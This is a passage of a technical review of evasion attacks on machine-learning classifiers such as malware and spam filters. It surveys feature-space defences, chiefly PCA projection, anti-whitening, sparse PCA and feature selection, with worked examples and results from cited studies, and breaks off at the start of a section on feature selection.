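# Feature-space transformations as defences against evasion attacks on classifiers

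## Evasion attacks, false negatives and the cost of evading a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Many classifiers in daily use are filters that block or let through emails, uploaded pictures or downloaded files. Someone who sends spam or malware has a reason to alter it until the filter lets it through. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input at test time (after training has ended) so that the classifier misclassifies it.

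Some defences transform every input before it reaches the classifier, which is trained on the transformed data. The transformation may be a projection onto fewer dimensions, a selection of features, a hash, a random distortion or a generative model that reconstructs the input. Defenders hope this makes evasion harder, but the record of earlier defences is a reason to ask how much harder, and in what way. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces evasion back to work from 1988 and to attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. It describes a history of defences that did well against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones.

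### Two kinds of error

A malware filter, for example, describes each file by a row of numbers, called features, such as how often a certain keyword occurs or whether the program requests permission to read text messages. The filter computes a score from these features and flags the file if the score is above a threshold. The decision boundary is the set of points at which the filter's decision changes. With two features this boundary is a line or a curve, and with ten thousand it is the equivalent surface in ten thousand dimensions.

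A false positive is a harmless input that the filter flags, and a false negative is a harmful input that it passes as harmless. The attacker usually needs only false negatives. A spammer, for example, gains nothing when a legitimate email goes to the junk folder. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* that similar logic applies to malware detection, fraud detection and the removal of hate speech. A vandal might instead want the filter to flag so many harmless inputs that its owner switches it off, but most of these defences are not meant to prevent that.

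Overall accuracy is a poor measure of security because the errors an attacker causes are all false negatives. In a hypothetical example, a filter receives 10,000 files, of which 100 are malicious, and the people who write the malware then learn to disguise it.

| | Before the disguise | After the disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files caught, of 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless files wrongly flagged, of 9,900 | 50 | 50 |
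| Accuracy | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| False-negative rate | 10% | 90% |

Accuracy drops by less than one percentage point while the attackers' successes rise from ten to ninety. A filter that passed every file would have 99.0% accuracy, higher than the real filter's under attack.

A robustness test needs a rate measured on malicious inputs alone. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026), for example, reports accuracy alongside an evasion rate, the percentage of malware samples that get past the detector. F1, a common summary score that combines the share of flagged files that are malicious with the share of malicious files that are flagged, can also mislead. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), F1 stayed stable while detection of adversarial malware collapsed. That experiment corrupted the training data, which is a different attack from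 evasion, but F1 can also stay high under evasion if most of the malware in the test is unaltered.

A false-negative rate means little without the false-positive rate, since a filter that flags everything has no false negatives. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) therefore reports false negatives with the false-positive rate fixed at 0.5%. An evasion rate also depends on which samples are counted. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a large study of Android malware, counts evasions only among malicious apps that every detector in the comparison caught before they were disguised. This is a fair way to compare attacks, but a low evasion rate in that study does not mean that little malware gets through, because the misclassification rate for 2022 malware was 63.8% even without any disguise.

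### Objects, features and the transformation

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) separates the problem space, which contains the real objects an attacker sends, such as programs and emails, from the feature space, which contains their numerical descriptions. A feature mapping φ converts an object z into its description x = φ(z).

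For images the two spaces nearly coincide, because the pixel values are the numbers and the attacker can set each one independently. For software they come apart. An attacker may work out which feature vector would pass the filter and then find no working program that has it, since φ does not in general run backwards. Even when such a program exists, getting to it is messy. To add one feature, the attacker may have to insert a piece of code along with its parameters and the libraries it depends on, and these bring features of their own, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. They can push the score in either direction. (Attacks that end in a real, working object are known as realizable attacks, and they matter most for defences that choose features by how hard they are to change.)

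The defence applies a transformation T to the input x and passes the result to a classifier g trained on transformed inputs. The defended system, or pipeline, is g(T(x)). Where T works on the raw object, as when a website recompresses every uploaded picture, x stands for that object.

The attacker makes changes before T is applied, so the cost of those changes must also be measured before T. A transformation that doubled every feature would double all distances in the transformed space without changing the attacker's cost.

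An input transformation T also differs from a change in learned features. Retraining a neural network alters its internal features by changing the weights of g, whereas T is a separate map that the defender can place in front of different classifiers. The classifier of Pfrommer and colleagues uses such a map. Before classifying x, it maps x to the pair (x − μ, |x − μ|), where μ is an average over the dataset.

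*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) reports that an undefended detector that adapts itself to new malware was surprisingly hard to evade with one black-box attack. The study's explanation, which may well be right, is that the adapted representation weakens the effect of small, local edits to a file. But this is evidence about what a network can learn, and it does not directly support placing a fixed map in front of one.

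### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

Calling a filter secure is meaningless without specifying which attackers it is secure against. Biggio and colleagues describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, and most later work follows some version of their scheme.

In an evasion attack, the attacker tries to get a malicious sample classified as legitimate. The sample only has to land just across the decision boundary, but the defender can undo such an attack by shifting the threshold slightly. Biggio and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who wants the score to be as low as possible.

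An attacker may know the training data, the features, the type of learning algorithm, the trained model, or the labels the classifier gives to inputs that the attacker submits. A white-box attacker knows the transformation, the classifier and all their parameters. An attacker with partial knowledge lacks some of the data, features, transformation or parameters. Few real attackers have full knowledge, but Pierazzi and colleagues justify assuming it by Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a defence should not depend on its own design staying secret.

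An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. NIST includes this knowledge in its definition of the white-box attacker, but for transformations it is useful to separate adaptive attacks from white-box access. A researcher can know every parameter of a pipeline and still run an off-the-shelf attack that T happens to break. An attacker who knows only that a website recompresses pictures can design an attack to account for it.

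Capability means the changes the attacker may make. Researchers usually express it as a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed under a stated measure, such as the number of words altered in an email or the largest shift in any pixel. The possible changes also depend on the domain. In a PDF file, for example, removing an embedded object without corrupting the document is hard, but appending new ones is easy.

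Biggio and colleagues based their main experiment on that last fact. They gathered 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDFs, described each by its counts of about 100 keywords, and allowed the attacker only to add keywords. An attacker with full knowledge of the classifier almost always evaded a linear one after as few as 5 to 10 additions. A second attacker, who knew the features and the type of classifier but neither the trained model nor its training data, did only slightly worse by training a substitute model to imitate the target, using 100 files that the target had labelled.

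### Distance to a linear boundary

For a linear classifier, we can calculate the smallest successful change exactly, which helps explain why so few additions were enough. Let the score be w·x + b, where w holds one weight per feature and b is a constant. The filter flags x when the score is positive, so the boundary is the set of points where w·x + b = 0.

Suppose a change δ carries x onto the boundary. Then w·(x + δ) + b = 0, and therefore w·δ = −(w·x + b). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖‖δ‖, where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. Put together, these give

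‖δ‖ ≥ |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

The shortest change that moves x to the boundary is δ = −(w·x + b)w/‖w‖², which is parallel to w. Its length, |w·x + b|/‖w‖, is the distance from x to the boundary. The attacker has to go slightly further to cross it. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses the formula for δ as the building block of its attack.

A linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5 gives a malicious file at x = (3, 4) a score of 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The length of w is 5, so the file is 20/5 = 4 from the boundary, and the smallest change that reaches the boundary is (−2.4, −3.2). A high score alone does not mean the classifier is safe from evasion, because multiplying w and b by ten raises the score to 200 without moving the boundary.

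The best way to evade the classifier depends on how one measures change. If the measure is the sum of all changes, the attacker should alter only the feature with the largest weight, here by 5. If it is the largest single change, shifting both features by 20/7, or about 2.9, is better. If the attacker can only add to the file, this particular file cannot evade detection, because both weights are positive and every addition raises the score. Additions could work against the PDF classifiers because some keywords counted in a file's favour. In most cases the attack began by repeatedly adding the one with the greatest weight until it reached a cap.

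A gradient attack extends the idea to curved boundaries. The gradient of a score gives the rate at which the score changes with each feature. It equals w everywhere for a linear classifier but varies from point to point for a neural network, so the attacker repeatedly computes it and takes a step that lowers the score. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, changing every feature by ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and, after each one, projects the input back into the budget. DeepFool treats the boundary as flat near the current point, moves the input by the amount the distance formula gives, and repeats until the label flips. Against a defended system, the attacker needs gradients of the whole pipeline, including T. If T has no useful gradient, the attacker can substitute the gradient of a similar smooth function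 (backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA). If T is random, the attacker can average over many draws (expectation over transformation, or EOT).

### Three costs

"Harder to evade" can mean that the attacker needs a larger change to the input, more computation to find that change, or more queries to the target. The literature often doesn't distinguish between these. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, for example, uses the average number of queries as a proxy for the complexity of an attack. This is a reasonable measure, but a defence can increase one of these requirements without increasing the others.

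The size of the smallest successful change depends only on the pipeline and the input, but the size of the change an attacker finds also depends on the search method. The DeepFool experiments showed this in 2015 on CaffeNet, an image classifier of the time. The fast gradient sign method took 50 milliseconds per image and needed changes averaging 3.5% of the image's length as a vector, while DeepFool took 510 milliseconds and needed changes averaging 0.27%. A defender who had tested CaffeNet only with the faster method would have overestimated its resistance by a factor of about thirteen.

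Defenders just as often make the opposite mistake and conclude from a failed search that no evading input exists. In experiments by Biggio and colleagues, neural networks at first looked much more secure than linear classifiers, because the score was almost flat around most malicious files and gradient descent stopped after a few steps. When the researchers added a term that drew the search towards known harmless files, evasion of the same networks rose sharply. Researchers now call it gradient masking when a defence hides useful gradients in this way but evading inputs still exist.

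Queries are a separate matter again. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, consider an attacker who sees only the target's decisions and must probe it again and again. They argue that a bare count of queries misses what such attackers care about. An innocent-looking upload costs next to nothing, while an upload that the filter flags may cost the attacker an account. They propose

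cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of all queries, Q_flagged the number that the filter flags, c₀ the small price of any query and c_flagged the much larger extra price of a flagged one.

The difference can reverse the ranking of attacks. On one image classifier, an attack called OPT made 9,731 queries, 4,975 of them flagged, to reach the same median size of change that HopSkipJump reached with 1,752 queries, 953 of them flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues then redesigned HopSkipJump to avoid flags. The new version cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but made 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones, which is worthwhile only if a flagged query is about a thousand times as bad for the attacker as an ordinary one. By 2026 query counts had dropped much further, at least for Android malware. McFadden and colleagues trained an attacker on substitute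 models and then tested it on detectors that returned only a label. It got 78.8% of the malware past them with a limit of twenty queries per app, and used 7.4 on average.

A rule that suspends accounts after two flagged uploads would hinder an attacker who has to query the target, but not a white-box attacker, who can run a private copy of the pipeline instead. It would also leave the decision boundary unchanged. A transformation that blocks gradients is similarly limited, because some attackers never compute a gradient. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made these examples by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation.

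### Adversarial training

Any claim for a transformation needs something to compare it with, and the usual choice is adversarial training: the defender attacks the classifier during training and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form,

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

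Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters, S for the set of permitted changes, y for the correct label, L for the loss (a measure of how wrong the answer is) and E for the average over the data. The inner part of the formula finds the permitted change to each training input that gives the highest loss. The outer part then adjusts the parameters to make that loss small on average. Training repeats these two steps.

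Researchers measure the result by robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack and budget. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reached more than 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, against their strongest attacks. In 2025 NIST listed adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as three classes of defence that had proved resilient. It also noted that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

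More recently, McFadden and colleagues put seven Android malware detectors through fifteen rounds of training. In each round they trained a new white-box attacker against the current detector, collected the disguised apps that evaded it, and retrained the detector on them. Afterwards, the same kind of attacker succeeded 9.9% of the time on average, and a different white-box attacker, not used in training, succeeded 16.3% of the time. Results varied widely between detectors, and the second attacker still evaded one of them in 51.2% of attempts. Mean F1 on clean data in the first month fell from 80.4 to 74.8, although over three years the trained detectors held up slightly better than the originals as malware evolved.

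The extent of the protection depends on the attacks used in training. When McFadden and colleagues trained the detectors against an older attack that makes the most damaging single change at each step, their own attacker still evaded detection 62.4% of the time. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* similarly concludes that adversarial training designed around attacks on images does not transfer to malware.

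The most revealing test withheld half of the available code changes from both the attacker and the defender during training. The evasion rate was 8.7% when the attacker could use only the changes seen in training, and 91.3% when it could use all of them. Adversarial training therefore needs a good list of what attackers will do, while many feature-space transformations don't, which is a reason to consider them even where adversarial training already works.

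## Projecting and rescaling features

To set up a projection, the defender needs only ordinary data. The defender finds the directions in which the data varies most and discards the others before classification. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, proposed a defence of this kind in which the transformation T is multiplication by a matrix B. It has three steps:

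1. Choose B by looking at the training data X.
2. Multiply the training data by B and train a classifier g on the result, BX.
3. Multiply every incoming input x by the same B and let g classify Bx.

A linear classifier already multiplies its input by weights, and so does the first layer of a neural network, so training could find B without a separate transformation. Bhagoji and colleagues reply that ordinary training aims at accuracy, so it won't necessarily find a B that resists attack. They also warn that, for a fixed set of training points, some choice of B will produce almost any classifier whose answers correlate positively with the true labels, so the defender needs a systematic rule for choosing it.

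### Principal component analysis

Their main rule is principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for describing data with fewer numbers. Most of their tests use MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional space. The points do not fill this space evenly, because neighbouring pixels tend to vary together and border pixels are nearly always zero.

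PCA first subtracts the average image from every image. The first principal component is the direction along which the centred images vary most. The second is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on until there are 784. Let C = XXᵀ/n be the covariance matrix of the n centred examples, and write C = UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are the principal components, and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the variance λᵢ along each of them, from largest to smallest.

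To keep k components, the defender takes the first k rows of Uᵀ as B. The product Bx then gives the position of x along each of those k directions. On MNIST, 331 components retain 99% of the variance, and Bhagoji and colleagues kept as few as 10. The method requires little computation. For n examples with d features, finding the components takes on the order of d²n + d³ operations, but this is done only once. Projecting each later input takes about dk multiplications.

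### Why low-variance directions help the attacker

Suppose two features are equally useful for telling malicious files from harmless ones, but one has a tenth of the other's standard deviation. It needs ten times the weight to have the same influence on the score. In general, the weight must be proportional to 1/√λᵢ, where λᵢ is the feature's variance. But an attacker can move a feature further than it usually varies, and a small move changes the score a lot when the weight is large.

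Suppose a classifier uses the score g = x_A + 10x_B, where x_A typically varies by about 1 and x_B by about 0.1. A malicious file at (1, 0.1) scores 2, with each feature contributing 1. The weight vector (1, 10) has length √101, or about 10.05, so the file lies 2/10.05 ≈ 0.199 from the boundary g = 0. The shortest change an attacker can make to reach the boundary is about (−0.020, −0.198), almost all of it in x_B.

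If the defender drops x_B and classifies by x_A alone, the file's score and the weight are both 1, so the distance to the boundary is 1, about five times as far as before. The distance grows because the score halves while the weight vector shrinks to a tenth of its length.

Bhagoji and colleagues looked for this pattern in a linear classifier trained on MNIST. Many components with very low variance had large weights, and the weights tended to shrink as the variance grew. The first component was an exception. It had the largest weight because it lies close to the direction that separates the class averages. When they trained on projected data instead, the relationship between variance and weight mostly disappeared.

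In the same example, projection makes the filter miss a second malicious file, at (−0.5, 0.1). This file scores 0.5 when the filter uses both features, so the filter narrowly catches it. Without x_B it scores −0.5 and gets through, even though the attacker has not disguised it. Projection helps only if the filter can still classify most files correctly using the remaining directions. PCA doesn't guarantee this, because it keeps the directions with the highest variance and ignores the labels.

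### Projection and rescaling as penalties

For one common type of linear classifier, the support vector machine, it is possible to work out exactly what B does to training. A support vector machine chooses its weights w and constant b to minimise

½wᵀw + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(wᵀxᵢ + b)),

where yᵢ is +1 or −1 according to the class of example i. The sum penalises errors and near misses. The term ½wᵀw penalises long weight vectors, which are the ones that bring the boundary close for a given score.

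If the defender trains on Bx instead, the machine learns a weight vector u by minimising

½uᵀu + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(uᵀBxᵢ + b)).

Since uᵀBx = (Bᵀu)ᵀx, the pipeline's weights on the original features are w = Bᵀu. If B is invertible, u = (Bᵀ)⁻¹w, and therefore

uᵀu = wᵀB⁻¹(Bᵀ)⁻¹w = wᵀ(BᵀB)⁻¹w.

The sum over the examples is the same function of w as before. An invertible B therefore changes only the penalty, from wᵀw to wᵀ(BᵀB)⁻¹w. (Bhagoji and colleagues print BBᵀ in place of BᵀB. The two are equal for a symmetric matrix but not in general. If B has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), for instance, BᵀB has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), while BBᵀ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1).)

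In the simplest case, B multiplies every feature by the same number s. The penalty becomes wᵀw/s², which is ordinary regularisation, the usual way of discouraging large weights. Other choices of B penalise weight more in some directions than in others. PCA, the extreme case, leaves the penalty unchanged for weight vectors built from the k components it keeps and rules out all others, as if their penalty were infinite.

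Bhagoji and colleagues also propose a softer version, called anti-whitening, which keeps every component but multiplies the i-th by λᵢ^(c/2), where c is a positive number that the defender chooses. In matrix form, B = Λ^(c/2)Uᵀ, so BᵀB = UΛᶜUᵀ = Cᶜ and the penalty is wᵀC⁻ᶜw. The classifier can still use a low-variance component, but it incurs a larger penalty for doing so.

In the example above, let the variances of x_A and x_B be 1 and 0.01. Without a transformation, a weight of 10 on x_B adds 50 to the penalty. With c = 1 it adds 5,000, and with c = 2 it adds 500,000, while the penalty for using x_A stays the same. Training will then put a large weight on x_B only if that prevents very many errors.

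Whitening, a common way of preparing data, does the reverse by rescaling all components to equal variance. This corresponds to c = −1 and a penalty of wᵀCw, which only lightly penalises weight on low-variance directions. By the same reasoning, scaling every feature to the same variance before training may make evasion easier if the attacker's effort depends on the size of changes in the original units.

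### An attacker does not need to invert the map

A projection discards information, so nobody can recover x from Bx. Wang and colleagues argued in 2016 that such a non-invertible transformation stops attackers. The idea has some appeal because an attacker might find a point in the smaller space that the classifier gets wrong, but have no way to turn it back into an actual input.

But the attacker can perturb the input x directly. A small change δ to x changes Bx by Bδ, which changes the score by about ∇g·(Bδ) = (Bᵀ∇g)·δ, where ∇g is the gradient of g at Bx. By the chain rule, the gradient of the whole pipeline with respect to x is Bᵀ∇g. Computing it requires the transpose of B, which always exists, but not the inverse.

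Suppose B is the single row (0.6, 0.8), which reduces two features to one number z, and the classifier's score is g(z) = 2z − 1. The input (1, 0.5) gives z = 1 and a score of 1. The gradient of g is 2, so Bᵀ∇g = (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2. The boundary is therefore 1/2 away, and the shortest change that reaches it is (−0.3, −0.4). The altered input (0.7, 0.1) gives z = 0.5 and a score of 0. Infinitely many inputs give z = 0.5, so B has no inverse, but the attacker needs only one of them.

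With PCA, the rows of B have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so BBᵀ is the identity matrix. The attacker can therefore reach any target point z in the smaller space by submitting x + Bᵀ(z − Bx), and the change has the same length in both spaces. The result may break other rules, such as the permitted range of a pixel, or, for software, may be a feature vector that no working program has. These constraints are a real obstacle for the attacker, but they exist with or without B.

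Bhagoji and colleagues did not rely on non-invertibility. For their white-box attacks on neural networks, they built B into the network as an extra linear layer, so that the attack followed the gradient through it. For linear classifiers, they replaced each weight vector w with Bᵀw in the formula for the shortest change. They say their aim is to increase the distance between an input and the nearest evading one, not to make the search harder. The defence is easy to test because the attacker's gradients are intact, so a failed attack is less likely to be due to gradient masking.

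The formula also explains why an attacker who knows B does much better than one who does not. The vector Bᵀ∇g lies within the directions that B keeps, so the white-box attacker wastes none of the budget on directions that B removes. An attacker who is unaware of B uses much of the budget on changes that the projection removes. Any protection against the white-box attacker has to come from the different weights that g learns.

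### Results on digits and sensor data

Bhagoji and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the pipeline classified the original input correctly and the altered one wrongly. On MNIST, any wrong digit counted. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and in most of the tests ε was the Euclidean length of the change. An ε of 0.5, spread evenly over all 784 pixels, changes each by about 0.018.

They tested a white-box attacker and two with partial knowledge. In the "classifier mismatch" setting, the attacker knew the training data, the architecture and the training settings, and so could reproduce the undefended classifier exactly, but was unaware of the defence. In the "architecture mismatch" setting, the attacker did not know the architecture either and prepared the attacks on a different network. (How well attacks transfer between models in general is a separate question.)

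The other dataset contains readings from smartphone motion sensors. It has 561 features and six activity classes, such as walking and sitting. The small network in the table has two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, and the larger one has three of 200.

| Classifier and data | Attacker | ε | Success without defence | Success with PCA (components kept) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, MNIST | White-box | 0.5 | 99% | 20% (80) |
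| Linear, MNIST | Unaware of B | 0.5 | 99% | 2% (80) |
| Linear, phone sensors | White-box | 0.5 | 77% | 48% (70) |
| Small network, MNIST | White-box, single gradient step | 1.0 | 41% | 17% (40) |
| Small network, MNIST | White-box, repeated optimisation | 1.0 | 65% | 30% (40) |
| Small network, MNIST | White-box, repeated optimisation | 1.5 | 90% | 64% (40) |
| Larger network, MNIST | Unaware of B, attacks made on small network | 1.5 | 51% | 13% (40) |

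The linear classifier on MNIST gained the most. With 80 components, the white-box attacker needed a budget of 0.95 to make it misclassify half of the test images, up from 0.16. This result is solid because the attack finds the smallest change that fools a linear classifier. Accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 91.5% to 90.6%. Keeping fewer than about 60 components added almost no further robustness.

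Keeping fewer components made the defence much more effective against the unaware attacker. At ε = 1.0, the attacker succeeded every time without the defence, but only 57% of the time when it kept 331 components, 6% with 100 and 1.4% with 10. Removing the directions that hold the last 1% of the variance still left more than half of the attacks working, so those directions account for only part of the classifier's vulnerability.

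Neural networks gained less than the linear classifier. To reach a misclassification rate of 60%, white-box attackers needed changes 1.5 to 2.2 times as large as before on the small network, depending on the attack, compared with six times on the linear classifier. The 2.2 figure is for the fast gradient sign method, where size means the largest change to any single pixel. With 40 components, accuracy fell from 97.5% to 96.7%. The gains in robustness are also less certain than those for the linear classifier, because a better search might find smaller changes that succeed.

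Anti-whitening with c = 2 protected the small network about as well as projection onto 40 principal components. The single-step attack succeeded 17.1% of the time at ε = 1.0, against 16.7% with projection, and 34% of the time at ε = 1.5, against 39%. Accuracy with anti-whitening was 97.3%, a smaller drop than projection caused. This fits the idea that some low-variance components are worth keeping if they are scaled down.

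On the sensor data, the only non-image data tested, the defence raised the budget needed for 90% misclassification from 0.65 to 0.93, a factor of only 1.4, and lowered accuracy from 96.7% to 94.4%. It improved robustness less and reduced accuracy more than it did for the linear classifier on MNIST.

Bhagoji and colleagues also tried adversarial training on the linear classifier for MNIST and found that it hardly helped. A linear model may be too inflexible to benefit from attacked examples. Projection therefore looked like the better defence for linear models. The researchers expected the two methods to work well together on neural networks.

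### The comparison with convolutional networks

Convolutional networks are the natural choice for digits because they apply the same small filters all over an image and so can use the relationships between neighbouring pixels. PCA turns the image into a list of k numbers with no spatial layout, so the filters no longer have neighbouring pixels to use. Bhagoji and colleagues acknowledged that their defence brought only a marginal improvement for the convolutional network they tried, probably for this reason, and that this limitation kept them from matching the best accuracy on MNIST.

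In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) rebuilt the defence with the same small fully connected network and trained 26 versions, which kept between 9 and 784 components. They attacked each version with full knowledge of it, aiming to produce a particular wrong digit. The version with 25 components was the hardest to fool, requiring on average a change nearly three times as large as the version with all 784.

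This broadly confirms what Bhagoji and colleagues had found. But Carlini and Wagner also attacked ordinary convolutional networks with no defence. Fooling almost any of these took larger changes than fooling the best projected network, and they classified 99.5% of unaltered digits correctly, compared with about 97% for the projected one. Replacing the fully connected network with a convolutional one would therefore have improved both accuracy and robustness without any projection.

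This comparison involves two different architectures, so it may not isolate the effect of PCA. Carlini and Wagner therefore ran a second experiment with the architecture held fixed. They projected each image onto the first principal components and then mapped it back to 28 × 28 pixels, using BᵀB in place of B, so that a convolutional network could take the result as input. With at least 25 components, the network reached 99% accuracy but was no more robust than the same kind of network without the projection.

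The second result weakens the case for projection as a general defence more than the first does. If low-variance directions were the main source of easy evasions, removing them should have helped the convolutional network too. More likely, the fully connected network had learned to rely on those directions and the convolutional network had not, or had other weaknesses that projection did not remove. There is therefore little reason to use PCA for images. Convolutional networks are not an alternative for data without a spatial layout, such as keyword counts, and the comparison does not show whether projection would help there.

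MNIST is also an unusually favourable dataset for testing the idea. Carlini and Wagner found that the last 74 of its principal components account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance, because they consist mostly of border pixels that are almost always zero. A typical attack changes those pixels, which makes attacked digits stand out. An earlier method used this difference to detect attacks, but an attacker can avoid detection by changing only the early components. Carlini and Wagner found no such difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

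Jere, Herbig and colleagues (2020) continued work on PCA-based detection in *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples*. They applied PCA to the rows of each single image instead of to a whole dataset, which made it practical for large photographs. They rebuilt each image from more and more components, and recorded how many it took before the network's prediction stopped changing and the confidence of that prediction. Using these two numbers, they detected attacked images with 93% accuracy across three networks and three attacks, but none of the attacks was designed to evade the detector. The paper also cites Carlini and Wagner as showing that PCA is an effective defence, when they concluded nearly the opposite.

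### Tests from 2024 and 2025

The idea persists that fewer dimensions give an attacker fewer ways to attack. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still describes dimensionality reduction as a useful technique for isolating adversarial noise, but recent experiments are less encouraging.

Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, note that PCA does not make models more robust in practice, citing two earlier studies. They illustrate why with birds and insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most birds from most insects, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak varies much less but distinguishes the two groups in these cases. PCA would favour wing length and might discard the beak.

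Haldar and colleagues attribute the problem to how slowly gradient descent learns to use low-variance features. Its steps must be small enough for the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, and these are the high-variance ones. If training stops too soon, the boundary separates the data correctly but passes closer to it than necessary. They prove versions of this for logistic regression and for a two-layer linear network. In their experiments, robustness improved greatly with much longer training and with second-order methods, which adapt the step to the curvature in each direction.

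This argument is nearly the reverse of the one for PCA, which is that classifiers rely too much on low-variance features. Each can be true for some data, depending on how the gap between the classes along the low-variance direction compares with the attacker's budget. A robust classifier should use beaks if they are hard to fake. But if the gap is 0.1 and the attacker can shift the feature by 0.2, training cannot make that feature safe.

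Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025), in *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, tested the combination Bhagoji and colleagues had hoped for, PCA with adversarial training. They built PCA into the network's input layer, so that attacks passed through it in both training and testing, and widened the other layers to make up for the lost capacity. On MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, the adversarially trained models lost accuracy on both attacked and unaltered images.

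Rao and colleagues suggest that PCA and adversarial training conflict because PCA looks for directions that fit the data closely, whereas adversarial training places the network's internal boundaries far from the data. Consistent with this, the weights of ordinarily trained networks resembled the leading principal components more than those of adversarially trained networks did. The evidence comes from an unusual architecture, chosen because it is easy to inspect. Its fully connected version classified only 66% of unaltered digits correctly after adversarial training, even without PCA. The result is a reason not to assume that the benefits of the two methods add up, but it does not show that they never do.

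Low dimension can also do harm by itself. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, studied networks whose learned weight matrices are close to low rank, so a few directions carry most of their effect. Two matrices can have the same overall size, measured by the sum of the squares of their singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its main directions), but differ in how much they amplify a change to the input. A matrix with four singular values of 1 lengthens no change, while a matrix with a single singular value of 2 doubles any change along its one direction. Barsbey and colleagues found that attacks exploit such sensitive directions, and that the weakness persists under adversarial training. A PCA matrix stretches nothing, so it does not have this weakness, but the classifier trained on its output can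 still develop it.

The most favourable recent result is for sparse PCA, a variant in which each component uses only a few of the original features. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, compared it with ordinary PCA on MNIST and on greyscale pictures of aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10. They kept 100 to 200 components, with about 5% of the weights non-zero in each sparse MNIST component, and trained a small fully connected network on the projected data. When the fast gradient sign method could change every MNIST pixel by up to 0.1, accuracy fell below 80% with ordinary PCA but stayed above 95% with sparse PCA. At 0.2, accuracy was close to chance with ordinary PCA and about 70% with sparse PCA. The gap was wider under multi-step attacks.

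Steunou and colleagues did not test a network without projection, so their experiment shows that sparse PCA beats ordinary PCA but not that either is better than using no projection. The size of the advantage also depended on how they measured the attacker's changes. On MNIST, when they limited the Euclidean length of the change, the two methods performed about equally against small changes and diverged only as the limit grew.

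The distance formula accounts for much of this. For a linear classifier with weights u on top of a projection W, the distance to the boundary is the score divided by a norm of Wᵀu. Steunou and colleagues use this distance as a certificate, a guarantee that no smaller change will work. If the attacker may change every pixel by up to ε, the relevant norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. In their formulation, each component has Euclidean length 1 in both methods, so this sum can be as large as √784 = 28 for a component that uses all 784 pixels, but at most √39, or about 6.2, for one that uses 39 pixels (5%). If the limit is instead on the Euclidean length of the change, the relevant norm is the Euclidean length of the weights. That is 1 for a single component in either method, so sparsity does not automatically help.

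Sparsity could even be a disadvantage if the attacker faces a limit on the total change to all pixels. The relevant norm is then the largest single weight, which must be at least 1/√39, or 0.16, in a component that uses 39 pixels, but can be as low as 1/28, or 0.036, in one that uses them all. Steunou and colleagues did not test such an attacker. An attacker who can alter a few features by a large amount would do best to target the ones a sparse component uses, so the defence depends partly on how hard those features are to change.

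## Selecting features that are costly to change

If a malware filter ignores the author field of a PDF, changing that field cannot affect the score. Feature selection is a transformation T that keeps some of the numbers in x and discards the rest, so the attacker gains nothing by changing the discarded ones. It is also a projection whose matrix B has a single 1 in each row and zeros elsewhere. Feature selection makes evasion harder only if the remaining features are harder to change than the discarded ones and the classifier still works with them alone.

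### Why ordinary selection can make evasion easier

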